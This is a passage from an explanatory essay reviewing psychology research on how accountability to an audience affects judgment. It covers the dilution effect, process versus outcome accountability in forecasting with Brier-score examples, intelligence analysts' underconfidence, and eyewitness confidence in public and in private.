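The participants had some reason to treat the extra facts as relevant, because people in ordinary conversation do not bring up unrelated things. The philosopher Paul Grice made this expectation of relevance one of the basic rules of conversation. If a researcher asks you to predict Robert's grades and tells you that he plays tennis, you may reasonably assume that the researcher mentioned tennis for a reason. Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection themselves and accepted much of it. They suspected that the effect would disappear if the extra facts were absurd enough, such as facts about methane storms on Jupiter.

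The objection applies especially to the accountable group, who expected an interview with the researchers about the kinds of information that people use to form impressions of others. The researchers had chosen the facts, so someone preparing for that interview might well want to have something to say about the tennis. The instructions did tell everyone that they might not find the information useful, but a participant could take that as politeness.

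Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, tested the defence with descriptions of a product. Irrelevant information weakened participants' judgments as usual, but not when the experimenters gave them reason to doubt that the normal rules of conversation applied. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support for this conclusion, if any. He found none in his own experiment with 224 participants or in his meta-analysis of the available studies. In his experiment, only people with a strong personal need for structure showed the dilution effect.

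Kemmelmeier's earlier work is also hard to reconcile with the conversational account. If people use irrelevant facts only because they assume that someone chose those facts for a reason, asking them to sort the useful facts from the useless ones should prevent dilution. In three experiments with 259 participants, reported in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2004), such instructions did not reduce dilution. It disappeared only when people removed the useless facts before making their judgment. A civil servant making a forecast might therefore do better to cross out irrelevant facts than to remind herself that they are irrelevant.

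In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) tried to present information so that it didn't seem to come from the experimenter. They gave 185 people a summary of a real court case in Paris about a fatal assault and asked how likely it was that the defendant had attacked the victim. Some then read that the defendant had repeatedly threatened the victim. Others read this and also that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. In one version this information came from witnesses, and in the other it had no named source.

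| Source and content of the new information | Belief in guilt before | Belief in guilt after |
|---|---|---|
| No named source, threats only | 60.7% | 69.9% |
| No named source, threats and irrelevant facts | 64.4% | 69.2% |
| Witnesses, threats only | 59.0% | 66.3% |
| Witnesses, threats and irrelevant facts | 62.7% | 61.3% |

The threats alone raised belief in guilt by 7 to 9 points. When the irrelevant facts were added, the rise was about 5 points if no source was named and disappeared if the information came from witnesses. Madsen and colleagues concluded that dilution does not depend on the information coming from the experimenter. However, the witness who described the clothes was a drug user with a serious personality disorder, while the one who described the threats was a respected social worker. Readers may have reasonably taken the prosecution's decision to call the drug user as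 a sign of a weak case.

A second study, in which 100 people estimated how a jury would react, supports this suspicion. When the social worker described the threats, adding the unreliable witness's remarks about strides and clothes cut the estimate from 71.6% to 63.8%. One participant commented that the prosecution might lose credibility by calling someone with nothing of substance to say. There was no dilution when the witnesses swapped statements, but in that version the unreliable witness's account of the threats had not raised belief in guilt, so there was no increase to dilute.

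Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, offer another explanation, which does not involve conversation. They argue that the irrelevant facts in the original experiments happened to make the person a less typical member of the relevant category. They found that other equally irrelevant facts could leave predictions unchanged or make them more extreme. If they are right, an accountable participant who learned that hardworking Robert wore glasses and carried a heavy bag might have become more extreme, and more mistaken, instead of more moderate.

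The expectation of relevance probably does not explain the whole dilution effect. It is much less clear whether it explains the extra dilution that an audience brings. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the conversational account. Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened*, rejected most of that defence but granted that it had raised an unanswered question about the role of motivation, meaning how hard people try to process what they read. An audience is one thing that makes people try harder. A direct test would tell participants that a computer had picked the facts at random, and have them expect to justify themselves to someone who had no part in choosing those facts.

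### Auditors and advertising staff

Auditors read a lot of irrelevant material and routinely have to justify their conclusions to other people. Several early studies found the dilution effect in auditors, but accountability did not change its size. Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, repeated the test with internal auditors and found that accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was. The level of management to which the auditors reported made no significant difference. Because these findings conflict, the doubling that Tetlock and Boettger found among students is a poor guide to how an audit committee will affect an auditor's judgment.

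Unlike Robert's judges, people at work also often know what their audience would like to hear. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy, in which account managers, researchers and creative staff from several agencies took part. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

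## Probability judgments when the method or the result is judged

The engineer could hold the civil servant to account by asking which reports she had read and why she had settled on 65%, or by waiting until the planned opening date to see whether the bridge was open. People are under process accountability when they expect their audience to evaluate how they reached a judgment, and under outcome accountability when they expect it to evaluate only whether the judgment proved right.

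*Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) compared accountability for the method with accountability for the result. The groups were set apart by a few sentences of instructions, which Potter (1998) describes in *Effects of process vs. outcome accountability, responsibility, and identifiability on solution quality*. One group expected an interview about how and why they had used certain information. Another expected feedback on their accuracy, with a prize for the top five. A third was promised anonymity. The second group was accountable only in a loose sense, since they had nobody to explain themselves to.

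### Scoring a probability

To compare such groups, researchers grade their probabilities, most often with the Brier score. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the civil servant gives the bridge an 80% chance of opening on time, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it does and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it opens late. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

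The score gives forecasters a reason to write down what they really believe. Suppose she privately thinks the chance is 70%. By her own estimate, writing 70% will earn her 0.21 on average. Writing 90% to sound decisive, or 50% to be safe, will earn her 0.25. (Researchers can reward language models for their stated confidence in the same way.)

Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*, showed how to split the average score over many forecasts into parts:

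Brier score = variance of outcomes + (average forecast − share of events that happened)² + variance of forecasts − 2 × covariance of forecasts and outcomes

The forecaster can't control the variance of the outcomes. The squared term measures how far her forecasts are too high or too low overall. The covariance measures how much higher her probabilities are for events that happen than for events that don't, which Yates considered the heart of forecasting skill. Her forecasts have to vary somewhat to separate the two. Any further variation is scatter, which is unrelated to whether the event happens.

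Suppose that five of ten bridges open on time. One forecaster gives each of these five a 70% chance and each of the others 30%, and scores 0.09. A second forecaster has the same average for each group, but gives the bridges that open on time 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the late ones 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. She scores 0.11, and the extra 0.02 is her scatter. Scatter can be justified, because someone who rightly considers one bridge riskier than another will give them different probabilities, and this counts as scatter if both open on time. More scatter is a bad sign when the forecaster gets no better at telling the two groups apart.

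Brier scores, where lower is better, also depend on how common the outcome is. Yates imagined one doctor who scores 0.13 on patients of whom 10% have a disease, and another who scores 0.23 on patients of whom 45% have it. The first doctor has the better score, but would have scored 0.09 by saying 10% for everyone. Saying 45% for everyone would have given the second doctor a score of about 0.25, so only the second doctor did better by judging patients individually.

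### Better calibration, but not better accuracy

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to judge how likely it was that someone held a particular attitude. Participants read background information about the person, only some of which helped predict the attitude. In Potter's account, those who expected an interview were better calibrated than both other groups. They were also worse at distinguishing people who held the attitude from people who didn't, because they tried to use the useless information too. This resembles the dilution effect in the predictions about Robert's grades.

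Outcome accountability had only harmful effects. It increased scatter, even compared with anonymity, which worsens the Brier score unless another component improves. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suspected that the pressure to be right had stressed people and made them less consistent.

Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, note that process accountability improved calibration only in the first experiment and discrimination only in the second, and that it did not improve overall accuracy.

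Later reviewers summarize this work much more briefly. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, cite it as showing that process accountability produces better-calibrated probability judgments. Tetlock and Mellers cite it, along with Tetlock and Kim's experiment, when describing conditions under which accountability improves calibration. Both statements are true of the first experiment, but a reader could easily conclude that the judgments were better overall.

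Calibration can improve without any gain in accuracy. The Brier score can also be written as the variance of the outcomes, plus a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for discrimination. Suppose the variance is 0.25, the penalty 0.03 and the credit 0.06, so the score is 0.22. If an expected interview cuts the penalty to 0.01 and the credit to 0.04, the score is still 0.22. The better calibration may have come from using useless facts, which can pull overconfident figures towards the middle. Yates warned in 1982 that researchers were emphasising calibration and perhaps neglecting more important qualities.

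### Simple and complex tasks

Process accountability might help more when a problem rewards careful analysis. To test this in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga (2011) had students learn to predict how popular mobile phones were with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons, and students saw the correct answer after each of 120 predictions.

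In the simple version, each feature added a fixed amount to a phone's popularity (three points for one feature, two for another and one for the last), plus random noise. In the complex version, phones with a middling total were the most popular, so the same feature could help one phone and hurt another. Students can solve the simple version by working out what each feature is worth, but for the complex version they do better by remembering individual phones and their popularity.

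The process group expected to be interviewed about their strategy and evaluated only on that strategy, while the outcome group expected to be evaluated only on their accuracy. All 131 students agreed that other students and instructors could see their evaluation scores, so the outcome group had an audience too. The process group made smaller errors on the simple task, but the groups' errors did not differ significantly on the complex task.

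A second experiment with 87 students had the same result. *Contingencies*, the de Langhe dissertation that contains the study, reports a typical error on the simple task of 2.46 points for the process group and 2.73 for the outcome group, on a scale from 0 to 10. Only students who did poorly on a short reasoning test benefited. The others presumably analysed the features whether or not they expected an interview.

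In these two experiments, outcome accountability stopped being a disadvantage on the complex task but did not improve performance, although Patil and colleagues report that it did. There was no anonymous group, so it is unclear whether process accountability helped on the simple task or outcome accountability hurt. Students predicted popularity without saying how sure they were, so the study measured their accuracy but not their certainty.

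Hoffmann and colleagues included groups that never had to justify their estimates, and they also asked about confidence. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to estimate how poisonous imaginary bugs were from features such as leg length. One group had to explain 20 of their 250 practice estimates well enough for another person to reproduce them, and did not know in advance which ones. A second experiment with 110 people used a simpler rule. In both experiments, people who had to explain their estimates were no more accurate than people who only made estimates.

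Writing an explanation lowered people's confidence slightly and briefly. After each estimate, people said how far off they thought they were. Right after writing an explanation, they expected an error about 0.2 standard deviations larger than average, but the difference was gone on the next estimate. People who only had to break their estimate down into the contribution of each feature showed no such drop. Hoffmann and colleagues had not predicted the drop and treat it as exploratory, but it is a fairly clear case of people stating less confidence without any sign that their judgments had changed. They may have felt real doubt when they tried to put their reasons into words, or they may have thought a modest rating suited a weak explanation.

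### Is it really the process that matters?

Patil and colleagues think the laboratory comparison is unfair to outcome accountability. In most experiments, people judged on their method don't know what their audience considers a good method, while people judged on their results usually know the standard, such as a statistical model's prediction or an expert's judgment. When people don't know an interviewer's standards, they have good reason to think of possible objections in advance, much as they do with a stranger whose politics they don't know. Employers often have detailed rules about method, so employees can satisfy their employer by following the rules, even if the rules are bad.

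Patil and colleagues also suspect that the two groups feel treated differently. An interviewer who asks how you reached your conclusion seems to take you seriously, whereas being scored for a possible bonus gives you little sign that anyone is interested in what you think. Small changes in wording may matter too, such as "we ask that you explain" instead of "you will be required to explain". This explanation is plausible, but they inferred it from the designs of past experiments and did not test it. A test would need to vary the tone and the clarity of the standard separately from whether the audience judges the method or the result.

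Potter treated the two accountable groups more equally in an experiment on solving an open-ended parking problem. Both had to write a justification. The process group explained how they had come up with their solutions, and the outcome group defended the solutions themselves. The process group's best solutions were worse than those of the outcome group and of people who didn't have to justify anything. However, Potter had not predicted this, and thinking up solutions is very different from estimating probabilities, so the result is mainly a reason to doubt that process accountability is always better.

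### Ten months of forecasts

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) made the comparison in a forecasting tournament with 1,850 participants. Over ten months, they could forecast up to 137 world events, such as whether Russia would officially annex more Ukrainian territory before 1 January 2015, and could revise their probabilities until the answer was known.

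The main groups all took the same online training, which taught guidelines such as looking up how often similar events had happened. Chang and colleagues then randomly assigned people to different kinds of accountability. They told the outcome group to be as accurate as possible by any method. They told the process group that only the quality of their method would count and that bad luck would not hurt their scores. Half of the process score depended on habits that accurate forecasters had shown in earlier years, such as updating often, and half on how useful other forecasters found a participant's written explanations. A hybrid group's score weighted process and accuracy equally.

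Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages. They added up the squared errors for every possible answer, including "no", so their Brier scores run from 0 to 2.

| What the group answered for | Brier score of the averaged forecasts |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Process and outcome | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The outcome group did best, contrary to most of the laboratory results. Individual forecasters in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on questions from early in the season, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. Over the whole season, the gap between individuals in the two groups was only 0.018. Averaging the forecasts may also exaggerate the outcome group's advantage. If outcome accountability adds scatter, as Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found, much of it will cancel out when hundreds of forecasts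 are averaged.

Practice with feedback may not explain the reversal, because de Langhe's students also got feedback after every prediction, and the process group still did better on the simple task. World politics is less predictable than the popularity of imaginary phones, and guidelines that worked in earlier years may miss new developments. The process group also had an incentive to spend time on work that raised their process scores but not their accuracy.

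In a separate comparison, forecasters who were accountable for outcomes did better than forecasters who were not accountable at all, scoring 0.282 against 0.411. Accountability may not explain the whole difference, because Chang and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched. The second group also got neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably matters little, since trained and untrained forecasters in the outcome condition did about equally well, but the lack of feedback could matter a great deal.

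The published results don't directly show whether accountability changed how certain the forecasters were. Every forecast states a degree of certainty, but the study did not collect separate confidence ratings or private forecasts, and the published comparison is of accuracy scores, not calibration. Chang and colleagues also measured the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. On this measure, the outcome group's averaged forecasts improved relative to the process group's much more clearly over the season than they did on the squared score. Plain distance rewards extreme forecasts, since someone who thinks an event is 70% likely can expect the best score by writing 100%. The outcome group may therefore have become more willing to give extreme probabilities, although it could also have become better at telling which events would happen.

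The process group wrote more persuasive explanations than the outcome group, although its own forecasts were not the most accurate. Readers changed their forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, compared with 8.2% from the outcome group. These changes usually made the readers' forecasts more accurate, by about the same amount whichever group the explanation came from.

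### Intelligence analysts who sound too unsure

Intelligence agencies also have to choose between judging analysts by their methods and judging them by their results. Tetlock and Mellers list the standards that a 2007 directive set for US analysts, and most of them concern method. Analysts must express their uncertainty or confidence properly, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider alternatives where appropriate. They must also be accurate, although according to the directive accuracy is sometimes hard to establish.

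A supervisor can see from a single report whether it mentions uncertainty, but needs many forecasts and their outcomes to check whether the amount of uncertainty was right. Even then, Tetlock and Mellers warn that managers could improve their units' forecasting scores by adding easy questions. Analysts may also defend an inflated warning by arguing that missing a real threat would have been much worse than raising a false alarm.

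Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, collected more than 1,500 forecasts that a Canadian intelligence unit had made over about six years. The analysts were good at telling what would happen from what wouldn't, and their probabilities were well calibrated. Mandel and Barnes explain in the Canadian magazine Policy Options that the small calibration errors were mostly underconfidence. Events that the analysts thought likely happened somewhat more often than their probabilities implied, and events they thought unlikely happened less often.

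Accountability could explain this underconfidence. An analyst who says 95% and is wrong may have to answer to angry officials, while few people will complain about an 80% forecast that comes true. Mandel and Barnes also found more underconfidence where the pressure to account for a forecast was probably greater. But they studied finished reports and could not assign analysts to an audience, so the forecasts that drew more scrutiny may have differed in other ways.

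High accuracy could also explain the underconfidence, since, as Mandel and Barnes point out, it is hard to be overconfident when you are nearly always right. If the evidence supports 97%, an analyst can easily err by 12 points downward, but by at most 3 points upward. Accuracy can't fully explain the result, however, because underconfidence was greater for harder forecasts, the opposite of the usual hard-easy effect.

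Underconfidence could also come from combining several people's opinions. Suppose two analysts start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that alone would make an event 80% likely. Together, their evidence makes the event about 94% likely. If they settle on 80% because they both said 80%, their report will be underconfident, even though neither was being cautious.

The wording of reports is another possible source of error. In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the same researchers translated terms such as "likely" into numbers for 2,013 forecasts and again found underconfidence. If an analyst uses "likely" to mean 90% and the researchers count it as 75%, the analyst will seem less confident than they were. But the analysts in the 2014 study gave numbers themselves, so translation cannot explain their underconfidence.

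Mandel and Barnes showed that an agency could correct much of the underconfidence by replacing the analysts' figures with more extreme ones. If 80% forecasts come true 90% of the time, for example, readers can treat 80% as 90%. The correction works whatever caused the underconfidence, so its success cannot show whether the analysts privately felt more certain than they wrote. An agency could test this by asking them for a confidential probability just before they write the one that policymakers will read.

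## Eyewitnesses stating their confidence in private and in public

In *Public Eyewitness Confidence Can Be Influenced by the Presence of Other Witnesses*, Shaw, Appio and colleagues (2007) asked the same eyewitnesses to rate their confidence both anonymously and in front of mock jurors.

Jurors rely heavily on a witness's confidence to judge whether the witness is right, and the US Supreme Court endorsed confidence as a sign of accuracy in Neil v. Biggers (1972). But most experiments on witness confidence had collected anonymous ratings on paper, while real witnesses speak in front of a judge, lawyers and a jury.

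### Witnesses whom nobody could contradict

In the first experiment, 48 students took part in groups of three or four. Each studied a booklet of 16 faces for 30 seconds, and the experimenters explained that everyone had a different set. A few minutes later, the students saw 16 faces on a screen, half of them from their own booklet. They said whether they had seen each face before and rated their confidence from 0 (totally guessing) to 10 (absolutely certain).

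The students answered anonymously for eight of the faces. For the other eight, they knew in advance that they would read their answers and ratings aloud to the rest of the group, who would act as jurors and judge how good their memory was. The jurors had studied different faces, so they could not tell whether an answer was right.

The students' average confidence was 6.67 in public and 6.24 in private. They were no more accurate in public, with 62.2% of answers correct compared with 63.3% in private. They could not have copied each other's confidence, because they all wrote down their ratings before anyone spoke.

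The second experiment, with 45 students, had a more courtroom-like setup. Each student sat in a witness chair facing the others and answered aloud as each face appeared. Average confidence was 7.07 in public and 6.36 in private, but accuracy was again no higher in public (58.1% against 61.7%). The public part always came second, so practice may have contributed to the higher confidence, although order had made no difference in the first experiment.

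These ratings are not probabilities, because someone who is guessing rates their confidence at 0 but still gets about half of these yes-or-no questions right. If we roughly convert the scale so that 0 means 50% and 10 means 100%, private confidence in the first experiment was about 81% and public confidence was about 83%. The students were therefore overconfident by nearly 20 points in private, and the audience made this slightly worse.

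### A lone witness and witnesses to the same scene

The students in these experiments took turns as witnesses, so they may have been trying to outdo each other. To remove any competition, Shaw and colleagues ran a third experiment in which one student in each group of three was the witness throughout and the other two were jurors. The 44 witnesses did the same task with faces and also gave a short reason for each answer. Their confidence was almost the same in public and in private.

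In the fourth experiment, 105 students played detectives investigating the disappearance of a student called Jennifer. They watched 31 slides of her apartment, for three seconds each, and then tried to pick the magazine, soda can or other object they had seen from four options. They answered four questions privately on paper and four aloud to another student, who played a judge and had not seen the slides. They gave their confidence as a percentage.

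Of the 105 detectives, 49 were each the only witness. The other 56 watched the slides with one to three others and knew that all of them would answer the same four questions in front of the judge. They waited in soundproof cubicles and came out one at a time, so they could not hear each other's answers, but the judge could compare them.

| Experiment and setting | Private confidence | Public confidence |
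|---|---|---|
| 1: several witnesses, different faces (0 to 10) | 6.24 | 6.67 |
| 2: several witnesses, different faces (0 to 10) | 6.36 | 7.07 |
| 3: one witness (0 to 10) | 6.28 | 6.25 |
| 4: one witness (0% to 100%) | 56.6 | 58.0 |
| 4: several witnesses, same scene (0% to 100%) | 62.0 | 52.0 |

Detectives who could be contradicted reported confidence 10 points lower in public than in private, with no significant change in accuracy. Two studies that Shaw and colleagues published in 2001 also found lower confidence in public, in groups that had looked at the same faces or watched the same video of a robbery. In the video study, each person answered different questions, so nobody else would give a conflicting answer, but the listeners had seen the robbery and might notice a mistake. People therefore seem to express less confidence when someone in the audience may know better, even if nobody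 will give a conflicting answer.

The risk of contradiction therefore seems to determine whether an audience raises or lowers confidence, but none of the four experiments varied this risk alone. The witnesses who raised their confidence and those who lowered it were also given different material and confidence scales, and only those who raised it took turns as jurors. A cleaner test would use only the apartment slides and tell half of the detectives that each had seen a different apartment.

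The contrast between lone detectives and groups in the fourth experiment is also less clear than it looks. Private confidence was 5.4 points higher in the groups, even though the procedure for private answers was the same for both. This difference may well be due to chance, but it contributes almost as much to the contrast as the 6-point difference in public confidence. The evidence that people in groups expressed less confidence in public than they did in private is stronger.

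### Why a lone witness might not show off

Shaw and colleagues explain their results by self-presentation, the effort to manage how one appears to others. Witnesses seem competent when they sound sure, but are embarrassed if they then turn out to be wrong. On this account, people would report lower confidence when others could expose a mistake, a strategy that Shaw and colleagues call "better safe than sorry".

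This caution makes sense, because an exposed mistake hurts a confident witness's credibility more than an unconfident one's. In an experiment from *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people read testimony about a car accident. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, readers at first found the confident witness more credible than the unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, readers found the unconfident one more credible.

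In the third experiment, lone witnesses showed no clear increase in confidence before the jury, although Shaw and colleagues had predicted one. This counts against the idea that self-presentation is only about impressing the jury, because a lone witness had jurors to impress and nobody to contradict them. The margin of error was roughly 0.3 points either way, so an undetected increase as large as the 0.43 points in the first experiment is unlikely.

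Shaw and colleagues concluded that witnesses mainly want to look better than other witnesses. This is plausible because people can easily compare confidence, but the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the results. They could test it by telling lone witnesses that the same jurors would also hear from someone who had seen a different event. If rivalry matters, those witnesses should express more confidence in public.

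The lone witnesses also help to rule out nervousness as an explanation. In the 1989 experiment on political opinions, accountable students felt more nervous, which could have lowered the certainty they expressed. Lone witnesses had to speak in front of people who were judging them, but their confidence did not change. An audience's presence alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough to change the confidence people state, at least in a low-stakes experiment with students.

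It is harder to say whether the other witnesses' private confidence changed or only what they stated. Accuracy stayed much the same, so they probably didn't search their memory any better or worse. But nobody rated the same answer both privately and publicly, because the two ratings were about different faces or objects. A student in the witness chair may have overstated their confidence or actually felt surer at that moment.

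For the detectives in groups, Shaw and colleagues report a correlation between confidence and accuracy of 0.38 in private and 0.50 in public, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The detectives may therefore have lowered all their figures by a similar amount, as the civil servant would if she took 20 points off every prediction. Shaw and colleagues don't give the detectives' average accuracy, so it is unclear whether the lower figures were better calibrated.

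### What the jurors believed

The mock jurors largely believed the witnesses who sounded sure. In the first two experiments, their ratings of a witness's memory correlated strongly with the witness's public confidence (0.82 and 0.80). Their ratings did not correlate reliably with the witness's accuracy (-0.22 and -0.13). In the third experiment, jurors also heard the witness's reasons, but their ratings still correlated with confidence (0.72) and not with accuracy (-0.14).

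However, the jurors had little else to judge by. The witnesses' confidence barely distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones, and their memories may not have differed in accuracy at all. If every witness had a 62% chance of getting each answer right, luck alone would give their scores on eight questions a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. The actual standard deviations in these three experiments were between 15 and 18 points.

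The judges in the fourth experiment did better, probably because the more confident detectives in this experiment tended to be more accurate. When judges heard several detectives, their ratings correlated 0.83 with the detectives' confidence and 0.51 with their accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was lower (0.25) for judges who heard only one detective, which may be because they couldn't see where several people disagreed on the same questions. Relying on confidence works reasonably well when it reflects accuracy, but it also means that a witness who exaggerates their confidence in public will be more convincing without being more reliable.

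### Preparing for cross-examination

These witnesses knew about their audience before they answered, but in a real case, a witness may identify a suspect months before a lawyer starts preparing them for trial. In *The tractability of eyewitness confidence and its implications for triers of fact*, Wells, Ferguson and Lindsay (1981) studied accountability that begins after the identification by staging a theft in front of 80 people who did not know it was an experiment.

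The witnesses then looked at a set of photographs, which included the thief for only some of them. Half of those who picked the thief and half of those who picked an innocent person met a "prosecutor", who suggested they rehearse answers to questions they might face under cross-examination. Wells and colleagues then showed the cross-examinations of 38 witnesses to 152 mock jurors.

The witnesses who had met the prosecutor reported more confidence than the others, mainly because the mistaken ones had become surer. As a result, confidence no longer helped distinguish accurate witnesses from mistaken ones. Mock jurors were also more likely to vote guilty after seeing a witness whom the prosecutor had briefed.

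Mistaken witnesses may have become more confident partly because their confidence had more room to rise. Among witnesses who were not briefed, confidence was somewhat related to accuracy, so the accurate witnesses were presumably more confident to begin with. Each group also had only nine or ten witnesses.

The briefing could have raised confidence through defensive bolstering, in which witnesses look for reasons why they picked the right person. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, suggest a simpler explanation, that rehearsing a memory makes it more vivid and easier to recall, which makes it feel more true even when it is false. Under either explanation, the witnesses would have become privately surer, although some may only have learned to appear more confident.

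The experiment tested the effect of advising witnesses to prepare for cross-examination. It did not compare witnesses who had an audience with witnesses who didn't, because all four groups were cross-examined. Another group that expected cross-examination but had no chance to rehearse would help separate the effect of expecting an audience from the effect of preparing for one.

### Explaining a confidence rating

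Expecting to explain themselves can also make witnesses' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. Kassin (1985), in *Eyewitness Identification*, found that confidence was more closely related to accuracy when witnesses first watched a video of themselves making the identification.

Kassin, Rigby and Castillo (1991), in *Accuracy-Confidence Correlation in Eyewitness Testimony*, followed this up with an experiment that also varied accountability. Shaw and colleagues report that some participants learned they would have to explain their confidence ratings to the experimenter, and that these participants' confidence was more closely related to their accuracy than that of participants who weren't told this.

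General caution cannot easily explain the stronger correlation between confidence and accuracy. If every witness takes 10 points off their confidence, the correlation stays the same. It rises only if witnesses who are right become more confident relative to those who are wrong. Those who expected to explain their ratings may have examined their memories more carefully, or they may have reported more precisely how confident they already felt.

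A stronger correlation between confidence and accuracy doesn't necessarily mean less overconfidence. If everyone who was right said 99% and everyone who was wrong said 90%, the correlation would be perfect, but the mistaken witnesses would still be extremely overconfident. Observers in the experiments by Kassin and colleagues could not tell accurate witnesses from inaccurate ones, so the stronger correlation did not help them decide whom to believe.

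Thinking about the identification does not always help. In *How not to enhance the confidence-accuracy relation*, Robinson and Johnson (1998) concluded from their experiments that paying attention to the process of identification harmed the relation between confidence and accuracy.

### Does timing explain the difference?

Preparing for cross-examination made witnesses' confidence less informative, while expecting to explain a rating made it more informative. Timing could explain the difference. The witnesses who met the prosecutor had already picked someone and so had a choice to defend, whereas those who expected to explain their confidence could still decide how much confidence to state.

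But the witnesses who met the prosecutor had not yet given the confidence ratings that Wells and colleagues compared, so they too could have chosen a lower figure. Tetlock and Kim's experiment suggests that warning people early that they will have to explain their judgments works largely by changing how they take in evidence. Witnesses warned after a crime cannot go back and watch it more carefully.

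The difference in what witnesses had to justify may matter more. A witness preparing to defend the claim "that's him" needs reasons why it is him, while one preparing to defend a confidence of 60% also needs reasons for doubt, because the obvious question is why they didn't say 90%. The audiences also differed, since a prosecutor wants the identification to hold up and an experimenter has no obvious preference. Only the witnesses who met the prosecutor received advice to rehearse.

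The timing of the warning may still matter, but these two experiments can't show how much. To find out, researchers would have to warn some witnesses before they identify anyone and others afterwards, and within each group ask some to justify their choice and others to justify their confidence.

### Recording confidence at the first identification

A witness can become much more confident between identifying a suspect and testifying. Wixted and Wells therefore recommend that police record the witness's confidence at the first identification, and that courts rely on this statement instead of later ones.

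Jennifer Thompson looked at photographs of suspects after she was raped. She hesitated for nearly five minutes before she picked out Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." Her confidence grew after the police gave her encouraging feedback, and at the trial in 1985 she was sure. Cotton spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. In 2000, Thompson wrote in the New York Times that she had been completely confident when she first identified him. She had apparently come to believe this, which suggests that she wasn't just exaggerating her confidence for the jury.

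Similar feedback has the same effect in experiments. Telling a mistaken witness "Good, you identified the suspect" raises the witness's confidence by about one standard deviation. The rise is smaller for accurate witnesses, much as it was with the prosecutor's briefing. Witnesses also misremember how confident they were before the feedback, so asking them in court can't replace a record made at the time.

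Other witnesses can have a similar influence. Luus and Wells (1994), in *Eyewitness confidence*, staged 70 thefts in front of pairs of people, then gave them misleading instructions and a set of photographs that didn't include the thief. 96% of them picked an innocent person. The researchers then told them whom the other witness had supposedly chosen. Wixted and Wells note that hearing that another witness picked the same person can raise confidence. That is a reasonable response to new evidence, but it can mislead jurors, who will count the same evidence twice if they are impressed by both the witnesses' agreement and the confidence it produced.

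In most cases where DNA evidence cleared someone a witness had misidentified, the witness had low confidence at first. In every such case that the legal scholar Brandon Garrett examined, the witness was highly confident by the trial. These cases show that early doubt can disappear, but because they include only mistakes, they cannot show how often witnesses who are sure at first are right.

To test whether confident witnesses are more accurate, researchers stage crimes and then show witnesses line-ups with or without the culprit. Many early studies found correlations of only 0 to 0.2 between confidence and accuracy, and several American courts have since told jurors to give little or no weight to confidence. A later analysis, by Sporer and colleagues in 1995, found a correlation of 0.41 among witnesses who picked someone. These witnesses matter most because someone who picks nobody will not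 testify that the defendant did it.

Even 0.41 may understate how useful confidence is, because a correlation can be low when calibration is perfect. Suppose half of a group of witnesses say they are 60% sure and are right 60% of the time, while the other half say 80% and are right 80% of the time. Their calibration is perfect, but the correlation between confidence and accuracy is only 0.22. If the two halves instead said 10% and 90%, and were again perfectly calibrated, the correlation would be 0.80. A juror wants to know how often witnesses with a given level of confidence are right, which the correlation does not measure.

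Wixted and Wells conclude that witnesses who are highly confident at the first identification are remarkably accurate, provided that the police follow five rules:

- The line-up includes only one suspect, and everyone else in it is known to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The witness hears that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer in charge does not know who the suspect is.
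- The witness states their confidence straight away.

Low confidence is a warning sign even if the police break these rules.

The rule about the officer also changes the witness's audience, because an officer who knows who the suspect is has a preferred answer and may reveal it. Garrioch and Brimacombe (2001) led some line-up administrators to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, although he was not in the line-up. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident than witnesses whose administrator had no such belief. All the administrators thought they had given no feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none.

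*Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration* (2025) suggests that the rule has limits. Researchers showed children and adults realistic videos and varied how long they could see the person they later had to identify. High confidence did not predict accuracy, possibly because witnesses don't allow enough for a poor view when they judge their own memory. This is only one study, but it is a reason for caution about witnesses who saw the culprit briefly.

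Even an early statement has an audience. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025), mock witnesses first described an event either to a person or to a chatbot. Those who spoke to a person were more confident at first than those who used the chatbot. By a later interview their confidence had dropped, while the chatbot group's had stayed about the same. The researchers suggest that a friendly interviewer may make people feel surer, though they call this speculative. Confidence did not predict accuracy in this study either, but the witnesses were recalling an event, not picking someone out of a line-up.

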